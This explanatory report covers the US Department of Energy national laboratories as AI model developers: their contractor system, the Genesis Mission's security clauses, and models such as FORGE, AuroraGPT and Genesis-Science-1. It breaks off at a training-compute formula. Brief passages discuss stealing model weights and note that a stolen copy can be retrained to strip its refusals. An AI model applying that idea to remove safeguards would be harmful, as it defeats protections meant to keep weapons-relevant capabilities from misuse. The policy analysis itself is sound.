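# US Department of Energy National Laboratories as AI Model Developers, and Their Security Record

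## The laboratories, their operators and the model files at stake

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. The oldest date from the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, and three still design and engineer the country's nuclear weapons. The others study subjects ranging from particle physics to battery chemistry, and several run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Laboratory staff now use such machines to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they also host models built elsewhere. A presidential order has supported this work since November 2025 through the Genesis Mission. Under the mission, the laboratories join companies and universities in applying AI to energy, science and national security, as DOE explains in *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

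### Science laboratories and weapons laboratories

Ten of the 17 laboratories answer to the Office of Science, the part of DOE that funds much of the country's physics, chemistry and scientific computing. The Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories* describes a range from single-purpose sites such as Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory outside Chicago, to broad ones such as nearby Argonne. Most of their work is unclassified and is published in journals. They also run user facilities, which are machines or instruments that outside researchers may apply to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* lists researchers funded by other agencies and by private companies among the users. The big open supercomputers work this way, so a university group with a good proposal can win an allocation of computing time and run its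 own code on a government machine.

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of the weapon. Much of their computing is classified and runs on separate networks. The three laboratories spent $10.7 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, half the total for the 16 contractor-run laboratories, as calculated from figures in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). The remaining four of the 17 laboratories answer to other DOE offices. They include Idaho, the centre for reactor research, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

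Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, both Office of Science laboratories, do some classified work, and the weapons laboratories publish a lot of ordinary science, so the organisation chart only roughly separates open work from secret work. The table lists the three weapons laboratories and the four Office of Science laboratories that spend the most, with Gallo's figures.

| Laboratory | Overseer | Contractor | Federally funded research, FY2024 |
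|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | $4.58 billion |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | $3.92 billion |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | $2.19 billion |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle | $2.09 billion |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | $1.59 billion |
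| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | $1.14 billion |
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne | $1.08 billion |

### How the contractor model works

Civil servants run one of the 17 laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* lists as the only one both owned and operated by the government. At the other 16, the scientists, technicians and system administrators work for a contractor.

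The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) traces management and operating contracts to the Army Corps of Engineers, which had to build an atomic bomb but did not employ the physicists or manufacturers it needed. The Corps therefore hired universities and companies to run government plants. Congress liked the result and carried the arrangement over to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and DOE later inherited it. DOE is still the only agency that uses these contracts. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put spending on them at almost $193 billion for fiscal years 2006 to 2016.

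Under such a contract, the government owns the site, and the contractor employs the staff and manages the work. DOE usually requires the winning bidder to set up a separate company for that laboratory, which may take outside work only where its contract allows. DOE chooses the programmes, oversees security and safety, relies on its own inspector general for audits, and keeps a field office of federal employees at each site. According to the department's guide, the contractors employ about 100,000 people and DOE employs about 14,000. The DOE figure is probably too high by now, because federal energy employees took the government's resignation offer in 2025, according to GAO data reported in *What's left of the federal government's energy innovation staff* (Allsup, 2026).

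Contracts seldom change hands. Pacific Northwest has operated under the same contract since 1964. The University of Chicago's company has run Argonne since 2006 and began a new five-year term on 1 October 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*). The best-known change was at Los Alamos, where DOE gave the contract to a new partnership, Triad, in 2018 after health and safety failures. One of Triad's three members, the University of California, had also belonged to the previous operator. When an operator loses a laboratory, the top management changes but nearly all of the workforce stays, including the people who hold the passwords.

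DOE issues numbered orders, which bind a laboratory's contractor once they are added to the list of directives in the same contract. In August 2026, the department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced a rewrite of its directives that it said would free researchers' time while "maintaining rigorous safety and security standards". According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives in this first phase, 34 of them in Berkeley's own contract. A new security order, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), is dated 5 August and was added to Fermilab's contract list on 18 August, the same day several older security orders were removed. Any audit from before that summer therefore measured the laboratories against different rules.

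DOE grades the contractor each year and sets a performance fee. Good grades at an Office of Science laboratory can also earn extra years on the contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration alone determines how much of the fee Livermore's contractor has earned, under its *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Los Alamos gives a rough idea of how much of this fee depends on security. For the year to September 2025, the agency put about $28.5 million at risk under six goals, and Triad earned 89 per cent of it. Security comes under the fourth goal, which was worth $4.27 million. One of that goal's seven objectives covers physical security and another covers information technology and cybersecurity; the other five cover waste handling, accounting, legal work, emergency planning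 and purchasing. Triad received 85 per cent of the fee for the goal as a whole, so shortcomings across all seven objectives cost it about $640,000, at a laboratory that had spent $3.9 billion of federal research money the year before. The agency has contracts of the same award-fee type at Livermore and Sandia.

The agency was pleased with Triad's cybersecurity, apart from delays in approving the security plans for its computer systems. A bad breach could also cost far more than an ordinary deduction, because DOE's contracts let it take away the whole fee for certain failures. But the fee is a weak year-to-year incentive to spend more on protecting computers.

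People who study the laboratories disagree about whether DOE supervises them too little or too much. According to Gallo, DOE has shifted since 2002 from checking individual decisions towards reviewing data that contractors collect about themselves. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration urged caution about this shift and wanted DOE to verify that each contractor's system could catch problems before they happened. That same year three think tanks, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Heritage Foundation, complained that hundreds of federal site staff were second-guessing routine decisions. The Los Alamos evaluation gives the academy's concern some support, because the National Nuclear Security Administration could not consistently rely on Triad's self-assessment system and Triad was late in telling the local federal office about drone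 incursions.

### What a stolen model is

Each AI model at stake here is a very large mathematical function. In training, a computer runs data through the function and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve the output. These learned numbers, called the model weights, hold the result of all the data and computing time that went into training, while the code around them is short and often standard. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model after copying the file of weights and a description of the model's layout, which is usually in a small text file in the same folder.

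Weight files are larger than most office files but small for a supercomputer centre. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a thumb drive. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk.

Training runs last for weeks and sometimes crash, so engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, often with the extra data needed to resume training. Adam, the most common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight, usually at higher precision than the weight itself, so a full checkpoint may be several times the size of the finished model file. One run can leave dozens of checkpoints in storage. A late checkpoint is almost as useful to a thief as the final model, and the extra data can make it more useful in one respect, because it lets the thief continue the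 training.

DOE has long experience guarding plutonium, but the theft of model weights is harder to detect and to undo. If a can of plutonium leaves a vault, the inventory no longer balances and somebody will eventually notice. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place and working. The only trace may be an unusual transfer in a network log, which helps only if someone kept the log and reads it. Recovering the stolen copy does little good, since the thief may have made more. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this with a private copy, and whoever has that copy can retrain it to remove the refusals the developer built in.

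An open-weight model does not need protection from theft, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. But laboratory staff can train such a model further on their own data, which produces a new file. If the data are sensitive, the new file may be too, because models can memorise passages from their training material and reproduce them on request. A free model trained for a few more weeks on weapons data could need more protection than an expensive one trained on published papers.

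### Secrets, clearances and insiders

Classified information at the laboratories comes under two legal systems. For most government secrets, an official decides under an executive order that disclosure would damage national security, and marks the material Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on how severe the damage would be. Restricted Data is instead defined by the Atomic Energy Act. In outline, the definition reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate power. New weapons information is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone having to classify it, though DOE can release particular facts from the category. An AI model trained entirely on public physics would therefore arguably have produced Restricted Data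 if it derived a weapon design.

Controlled unclassified information ranks below both systems. It is not legally secret, but law or policy still requires its holders to protect it. Typical examples are export-controlled technical data and personal records. A sensitive model at a laboratory that does no classified work would most likely fall into this category. DOE was slow to introduce rules for such information and has changed them quickly since. An entry dated May 2022 in the University of California's contract list for Berkeley Lab set a deadline of May 2025 for full compliance with DOE's order on it. Fermilab's list dropped the same order, among others, in August 2026.

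Access to classified material requires a clearance. The usual names are Secret and Top Secret, but the Department of Energy uses its own terms because its clearances also give access to Restricted Data and nuclear material. A Q clearance corresponds roughly to Top Secret. An L clearance corresponds roughly to Secret and gives much narrower access to weapons information. Under the Department's *Personnel Security* (2022), nobody gets classified information solely because of a clearance, office or position; they must also need it for their job.

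Clearances are a defence against insiders, people to whom the laboratory has given access, such as employees, subcontractors, visiting scientists and outside researchers with a computing allocation. Outsiders must first break in, for instance through a software flaw or with a stolen password. Firewalls and an air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, hold off outsiders but do little to stop a system administrator from copying files to a portable disk. Laboratories guard against insiders with background checks, limits on what any one person can open, and records of who copied what. The two threats overlap in practice. An intruder with a stolen password is logged in as a member of staff, and a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit an employee than to defeat a firewall.

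Thousands of outsiders hold legitimate accounts at an open supercomputer centre, and most of the people with access have never had a clearance investigation. Nearly everyone near the classified machines at a weapons laboratory has had one, but the Cox Report, a congressional investigation of Chinese espionage, concluded in 1999 that weapon secrets had still got out. Which of the models that the laboratories now hold need protecting, and from whom? Have the laboratories shown that they can protect them?

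## From the FASST proposal to the Genesis Mission

The federal government has twice asked the laboratories to build large AI models for science. The Biden administration proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) in 2024, and the plan ended with that administration. The Trump administration's Genesis Mission includes most of what FASST proposed and is well under way, though Congress has appropriated little new money for it.

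### FASST and the Senate bill

Supporters of a big AI programme at DOE doubted from the start that the ordinary budget could pay for it. In 2023 Congress was proposing to cut the department's advanced computing research by 5 per cent, to just over $1 billion. The American Institute of Physics reported that Dan Reed, who chaired the committee advising that research programme, thought only emergency funding outside the normal process would work. The president's budget request the next year contained $455 million. In Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies called this a starting point and said tens of billions of dollars were needed over five years.

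DOE published its plan that July. According to *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the laboratories would prepare data from their user facilities for AI training, build more energy-efficient AI supercomputers and develop foundation models. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to particular tasks.

The legal authority was to come from a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the same month. It divided FASST into four parts:

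- collecting and preparing training data, both open and classified
- building computers and AI platforms, again both open and classified
- developing foundation models for open science and for national security
- adapting those models to specific problems in science, energy and defence.

DOE would also have set up at least eight AI centres at the laboratories, hired at least 500 researchers and run a programme to evaluate AI risks, such as whether a model could help someone produce nuclear weapons information. The bill as introduced would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, more than twice the annual budget of the computing programme that Reed's committee advised.

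The bill's definition of a foundation model covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing "a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. Read literally, the bill directed the laboratories to build models whose theft would be dangerous. But its cybersecurity clause protected only the "integrity and confidentiality of collected and analyzed data". Another passage called for research into ways to secure classified national security models but set no standard for doing so.

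The Senate energy committee approved a rewritten version in November 2024. The new text had more on security, including a new section on counterintelligence reviews of visitors from high-risk countries. It dropped the $2.4 billion a year. The bill went no further, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act*. FASST itself ended with the Biden administration, according to notes kept by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, who treats Genesis as its replacement.

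### What the executive order tells DOE to build

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Section 2 makes the energy secretary responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE and gives general leadership to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the mission, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

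Section 3(a) requires DOE to run an American Science and Security Platform. The platform must offer supercomputers and secure cloud computing, simulation and design tools, scientific datasets, equipment for automated experiments, and foundation models for each field of science it covers. It must also offer AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A materials scientist might, for example, ask an agent to search old measurements, run simulations of promising alloys and send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory. The agent would need access to the data, models and machines, so each agent is another account that an intruder could misuse.

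DOE is assembling the platform from parts the laboratories already run. Its slide deck *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (27 March 2026) describes two main efforts. The American Science Cloud is a shared service where researchers find data, train models and run them. The Transformational AI Models Consortium develops common software for models and agents, with separate teams for evaluation, safety and security, and AI self-improvement. The slides list 17 initial infrastructure partners, including the large open computing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley. The NNSA funds its own teams, which work with both efforts.

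FASST and Genesis share a core of data, computers and models. Genesis adds agents and robotic laboratories, and involves many more agencies. The order has no risk evaluation programme like the one in the Senate bill.

It also has a weaker legal footing than the bill would have had. An executive order can't create funding or new legal authority (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*), and a later president can revoke it. A one-page House bill, the *GENESIS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would give the order the force of law. It was introduced in December 2025 and sent to committee.

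### The deadlines

The order gave the energy secretary five main deadlines in its first nine months.

| Deadline | Task | What DOE had shown publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send the White House at least 20 science and technology challenges | List of 26 published on 12 February |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify computing, storage and network resources | 17 infrastructure partners named by 27 March |
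| 120 days (24 March) | Choose initial data and models, and plan how to bring in other datasets with suitable cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and user-vetting plan still in preparation on 27 March |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments | Money for four robotics testbeds announced in October |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Platform access promised to award winners on 22 July |

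DOE did not have to publish anything for these tasks, so outsiders can only partly judge whether it met the deadlines. It had 60 days to send a list of challenges to the White House, which then had 30 days to expand it. Going by the date in Zhang (2026), DOE published the challenges within those 30 days, so it probably met the 60-day deadline. It may well have finished the inventory of computers by its 90-day deadline too, since the March slides include a detailed timeline of machines.

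The 120-day deadline is the one DOE most likely missed, at least in part. One of the slides, dated three days after the deadline, has a note that a department-wide expert group "is devising cybersecurity and user vetting plan". DOE may have completed a narrower plan for the datasets, which is all that section 3(d) strictly required, while the group worked on the wider platform. Still, the platform's builders were connecting laboratories and choosing partners before they had settled how to vet users. Earlier in the year a DOE official had promised to deliver the order's goals "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

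The evidence that the Department of Energy (DOE) met the two summer deadlines is indirect. DOE's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) reports $30 million over three years for the robotics testbeds. This funding looks like a result of the 240-day review, but it does not show when the review was completed. The 270-day task was easy to meet because the secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, subject to available money. DOE probably met it, since the White House was describing the platform as already built by July.

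Section 6 also requires a yearly report to the president, with the first due by 24 November 2026. It must cover the platform's status, integration between laboratories, users, research results, partnerships and any further needs, but security incidents are not a listed topic.

### The security clauses

Under the general rule in Section 3(b), the secretary must take the steps needed to ensure that DOE runs the platform in a way that "meets security requirements consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission". These requirements cover "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards and best practices". Supply chain rules concern the origin of hardware and software. The word "applicable" means that DOE must apply existing rules to the new platform, and the clause sets no higher level of protection.

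Section 5(c) goes further, but it concerns outsiders. DOE must structure its partnerships with companies, universities and others "to preserve the security of Federal research assets and maximize public benefit". The secretary has four duties under it:

- to write standard partnership agreements, including agreements on using data and sharing models
- to set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use
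- to impose "uniform and stringent data access and management processes and cybersecurity standards" on non-federal collaborators who use datasets, models or computing environments, and to require compliance with classification, privacy and export-control law
- to establish procedures that ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators seeking access to the mission's resources.

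The order does not define the highest standards of vetting. At a weapons laboratory, the phrase might mean a Q clearance, which would exclude most of the scientists the mission is meant to attract. At an open computing centre, it could mean an identity check and a search of sanctions lists. A few weeks after the order, Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that it did not specify who could use the platform or how DOE would vet them. Section 5(c) also has no deadline. Section 5(b) calls for fellowships and internships that give students access to the platform, and section 5(d) requires Kratsios to look for opportunities for international collaboration. Other agencies that contribute data are only "encouraged" to adopt suitable security measures.

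The order sets no standard for model weights or checkpoints. Its closest provision lists models among the things that outside collaborators may use under strict rules. Protection for a weight file therefore depends on whether it counts as classified or as controlled unclassified information. A very capable model trained entirely on published science may be neither, even if a foreign government badly wants it.

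DOE's later public documents do not fill this gap. The March slides list authentication, access control, "risk ownership" (presumably who answers for a failure) and secure enclaves (closed-off areas for sensitive work) as parts of the American Science Cloud. They also include a call for research proposals on cybersecurity for AI-driven science. They contain no rules on who may copy weights, where laboratories may store them or how strongly to guard them. A DOE official told FedScoop that the department had used red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, "from day one". That is useful, but testers also need to know what level of attack the system should withstand. DOE may have set such a level in classified rules or in its agreements with partners.

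Gil himself leans towards openness. In a *Science* article published the day after the launch, he and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued that scientists should make the data, methods and code behind AI results available for scrutiny, and that funders should encourage open-source models, as McKenzie reported. This is sensible for much of the laboratories' science, but someone has to decide which models to publish before their files are on a widely shared platform.

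### Money, projects and partners in late 2026

In July 2026, during the mission's first year, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The commitments include datasets and research facilities as well as awards, so the total is not a cash budget for the laboratories. AIP reported that Gil had announced over $250 million from DOE's budget for research awards, while the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million for fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion after that.

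Several of the new challenges involve sensitive data. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use DOE's supercomputers to train models on health records and genetic data to detect disease early. The NNSA will use AI to speed up the design and certification of nuclear weapon components and to trace the origin of nuclear material. One of DOE's original 26 challenges is to digitise eight decades of nuclear research into a searchable database. This would make the research more useful to scientists, but also to anyone else who obtained the database if it leaked.

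DOE chose its first 278 projects in July. It received more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). Small Phase I projects receive $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to show that an AI method is promising. Phase II projects normally receive $6 million to $15 million over three years. The largest award, $60 million, is for nuclear energy. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects and the laboratories lead 87, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

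Those projects involve 342 institutions, including 157 companies, 142 universities and only 16 DOE laboratories. The winners gain access to the platform, including its agents, supercomputers and models supplied by industry. The vetting clause is therefore one of the most important parts of the order in practice, because most of the institutions that must handle the platform's data and models safely are outside DOE's laboratory system.

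In October DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards. They include a project led by Berkeley Lab to design and run particle accelerators with AI, and one led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems to simulate its fusion machine. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the sum of the July and October awards.

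Companies contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE set up in February 2026 to match laboratories with outside partners. By July, its members had pledged over $800 million. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. Nvidia accounts for $1 billion, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million. Nvidia and AMD also supply chips for new DOE supercomputers, so they have a commercial interest in the mission's success. A credit for a company's own product costs the company less than its stated value.

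Credits have one security advantage, because a commercial model's weights normally stay with the company when researchers use the model through its servers. A laboratory has to guard the weights only when it hosts the model itself, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI models on a classified computer.

### The dispute over research funds

In an interview a year after the launch, Gil described his hope for an "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade.

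The order provided no money for the awards. Sokhansanj and Arnold identify $150 million for AI models in the 2025 budget reconciliation law, available until September 2026. DOE announced more than twice that amount, $320 million, in platform and model awards in December 2025, which insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) describes. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* attributes most of the funding for those awards and for the later call for projects to DOE's regular appropriations or the laboratories' discretionary research funds. Lockwood likewise understood that the $293 million DOE offered in March was not new investment.

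Almeida (2026) made the most serious allegation, writing on a company blog that nuclear physicists at the laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third. He wrote that this happened although Congress had rejected the administration's proposed 7 per cent cut to the Office of Science and kept its funding fairly steady. A company blog post is thin evidence for so large a cut. The general complaint is more plausible. If the office's budget stays flat and a new programme takes hundreds of millions of dollars from it, other work must receive less, unless DOE would have spent the money on similar AI projects anyway. It probably would have spent some of it that way, since IFP notes that Genesis includes efforts the Office of Science was already funding.

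The argument is likely to continue, because the administration later asked for a 15 per cent cut to the Office of Science. A House committee proposed a 1 per cent increase instead, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026). In September the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists at universities, companies and laboratories, asked the administration to seek at least $10 billion for the office in fiscal year 2028, about $1.6 billion more than in 2026. The coalition put the physical sciences and other core research first, but also wanted $600 million more for national missions, including Genesis.

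## What models the laboratories train, and how large they could go

Laboratory staff were training language models before the Genesis Mission began. The models they have finished are small by commercial standards, but the laboratories' open supercomputers could train much larger ones.

### Oak Ridge: FORGE and the trillion-parameter test

FORGE is a family of language models for science that Oak Ridge staff trained on Frontier, the laboratory's largest supercomputer. The training text came from more than 200 million scientific articles and totaled 257 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Yin, Dash and colleagues, *FORGE*, 2023).

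Anyone can download the 13 finished FORGE models, so there is little reason to steal them. They range from 1.44 billion to 22.4 billion parameters, and six of the small ones each cover a single field, such as biology or materials science. FORGE did at least as well as comparable open models in 2023, but the sample text that Yin and colleagues give beside the download links, on the uses of certain alloys, is barely grammatical.

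Oak Ridge later turned FORGE into a speed test for supercomputers. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reports that Frontier processed 261,000 tokens a second on 128 of its nodes, the linked computers that make up the machine. At that rate, the largest FORGE model takes about 11 days to train on little more than 1 per cent of Frontier.

Another Oak Ridge team tested whether Frontier could train a model about 45 times larger. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) calculated that a trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training. Each of Frontier's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, has 64 gigabytes. The team therefore split the model into 64 groups of layers and divided each group among eight GPUs, so one copy of the model used 512 GPUs. They then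 ran up to six copies at once on different data, using 3,072 GPUs.

The GPUs sustained 32 per cent of their theoretical peak speed, a respectable result on AMD chips at a time when most training software was written for Nvidia's. The team was measuring speed, so it trained the trillion-parameter model for only ten iterations, which left the model's weights close to random. At the measured speed, the same 3,072 GPUs would have needed about 20 years to train it on 20 trillion tokens.

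### Argonne: AuroraGPT

TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described Argonne's AuroraGPT early on as a trillion-parameter model already in training. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes a planned series of models, ranging from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. The main model that Argonne has described as complete has 7 billion.

The team started from the design of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit the Intel chips in Aurora, Argonne's largest supercomputer. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reports that they then trained the resulting model on 2 trillion tokens. According to an undated slide deck also titled *AuroraGPT*, this run used 64 of Aurora's more than 10,000 nodes. The deck also describes a smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, that the team trained on 7 trillion tokens.

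Argonne paid for AuroraGPT from its internal research fund. The training data are mostly public. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) lists web text, computer code and large collections of scientific papers, with a target of about 100 million papers. The planned safety tests include WMDP, a set of questions that measures knowledge useful for making biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model that did well on WMDP might deserve protection even if all its training data were public.

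By September 2025 Argonne was running four versions of AuroraGPT for its staff and the users of its computing centre. The service offered about 30 models, and nearly all the others were open-weight models developed elsewhere, including Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. Argonne had downloaded the weights to its own cluster. It has since extended the service to Aurora, with both commercial and in-house models, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). Thakur lists models for the wider scientific community among the project's intended results, so Argonne probably plans to publish AuroraGPT in some form.

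In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Intel researchers Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) describe using Aurora to train Mula, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 4 trillion tokens. Mula averaged 67.0 per cent on standard tests, against 68.5 for a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers also built a 220-billion-parameter version, but stopped training it after 100 billion tokens because they only wanted to test whether training would scale. Training did scale. The software was about 90 per cent as efficient on 12,288 of Aurora's 127,488 GPU tiles (each GPU has two) as it was on 384.

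The large Mula is a mixture-of-experts model, a design now common among large language models. Most of its layers contain 240 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. The model therefore uses only about 10 billion of its 220 billion parameters, called its active parameters, on a given token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much compute training takes, while the size of the weight file depends on all 220 billion.

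### The Genesis model consortium

DOE began funding the Transformational AI Models Consortium with awards in December 2025. In DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, Gil called the consortium and the American Science Cloud the source of the technologies and "AI-ready data sets" that the Genesis Mission needs. *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a DOE fact sheet from April 2026, describes the models in more detail. Experts from all 17 laboratories are to work on them.

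Some will be specialised scientific models. An example from before the mission is *AERIS* (2025), a weather model trained on Aurora. Others will be surrogates, which learn to imitate a slow simulation and approximate its results much faster. A surrogate for a battery simulation is harmless, but one that imitates a weapons code could be as sensitive as the code itself.

The team will also produce agents based on the best models from American companies, and reasoning models "tuned" for DOE and the NNSA, meaning commercial models that staff adapt to the two agencies' work. The tuned models may be the most important item on the list for security, because the starting model is more capable than anything the laboratories have trained, and tuning could add information that the company never had.

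Reflection AI, an American start-up, has agreed to supply models that DOE can customise for its own data, and will use DOE computers as part of the deal, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). As of May 2026, the company had not publicly released a leading open-weight model, but it planned to do so later that year. Meta has also promoted the use of its models in the first Genesis projects.

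All the team's models and agents will go into one searchable repository for both DOE and the NNSA. DOE describes the repository as secure. The fact sheet contains no model sizes, no list of the models DOE will publish, and no explanation of how the repository will separate those models from the rest.

### Genesis-Science-1

DOE's most ambitious language model is Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), which it is developing with Arcee AI, a San Francisco company that builds open-weight models. In *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), dated 22 July, Arcee AI promised a "trillion-parameter-class" model, with its weights and a technical report, "later this year".

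According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company is responsible for securing the computing, preparing the data, and training and releasing the model. The laboratories supply scientific material, choose realistic tasks and judge the results. The unfinished checkpoints are therefore probably on computers that Arcee owns or rents, where DOE's rules for its own machines would not automatically apply.

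Arcee has some experience at this scale. Its largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Arcee says its entire 2025 model range cost about $20 million, including salaries (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). GS1 will use the next generation of the Trinity family.

**Training on research workflows.** Most language models learn mainly from finished text. Arcee also plans to train GS1 on the work that leads to a published result. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes training environments called workbenches, each of which reconstructs a piece of research with its code, data, logs, partial results and failures. A workbench might contain an old Fortran program and a simulation that stopped halfway. GS1 would have to find out what went wrong, repair the code, decide whether to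 restart the run, and write a report that another scientist could check.

Automatic tests and expert reviewers will score such attempts. Some of the workbenches are for reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. GS1 will use approved tools in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while the surrounding system records its commands and code changes. People will have to approve decisions on safety, security, publication and the use of computing time. DOE has said that it will not give GS1 blanket access to its systems, but it can't stop other people who download the model from giving it blanket access to theirs.

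**Outside contributors.** Universities, companies, non-profit organisations and laboratories can all offer material. Arcee first advertised an initial deadline of 6 August. The Department of Energy (2026) published its launch notice a day after that, and the deadline moved to 14 August. Successful applicants then had until 28 August to deliver text, code and other data for the early stages of training, according to the programme's website (Department of Energy, 2026). Workbenches, tests and expert demonstrations were due on 14 September. DOE expects further rounds every three months.

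Applicants first send only a description of their material, and they set the terms for its use. The review then covers scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for expert evaluation, technical integration, and final selection. Contributors keep ownership of their material, get early access to test the model, and receive credit in the technical report. Material from the laboratories must also pass DOE's release review.

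That review matters more for security than any protection on the finished file. Old logs and half-working code are valuable for training because nobody has tidied them up, but for the same reason they may contain an unnoticed password or export-controlled routine. Once people have downloaded the weights, DOE can't recall them or any such details the model has memorised. Two weeks between application and delivery seems short for careful checking, unless the contributors had done most of it beforehand.

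DOE wants open weights so that its laboratories can run models on their own computers without sending sensitive data elsewhere. A laboratory that holds the weights can also keep one version for years, which makes old experiments easier to repeat, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model it offers over the internet. The laboratory can also train the model further for a narrow field without asking the supplier.

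Existing open-weight models already offer these advantages, as Argonne's menu of models shows. The case for building a new one depends more on where it comes from. Arcee argues that a national laboratory should care who trained a model, what licence it carries, and which country's laws bind the company. It praises Chinese open models but says the United States produces too few capable ones. Arcee has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is reasonable for an institution that wants to use a model on sensitive work. Publishing GS1 will also make it available to Chinese laboratories.

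DOE and Arcee do not appear to have released GS1 by early December 2026. The mission's main page, which DOE updated on 18 September, listed the launch of the open-models programme among its recent news but no finished model. The timetable was tight, since the first workbenches were due in mid-September and Arcee had promised the weights by the end of the year.

### How much computing a large model needs

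A common rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train a language model:

**training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

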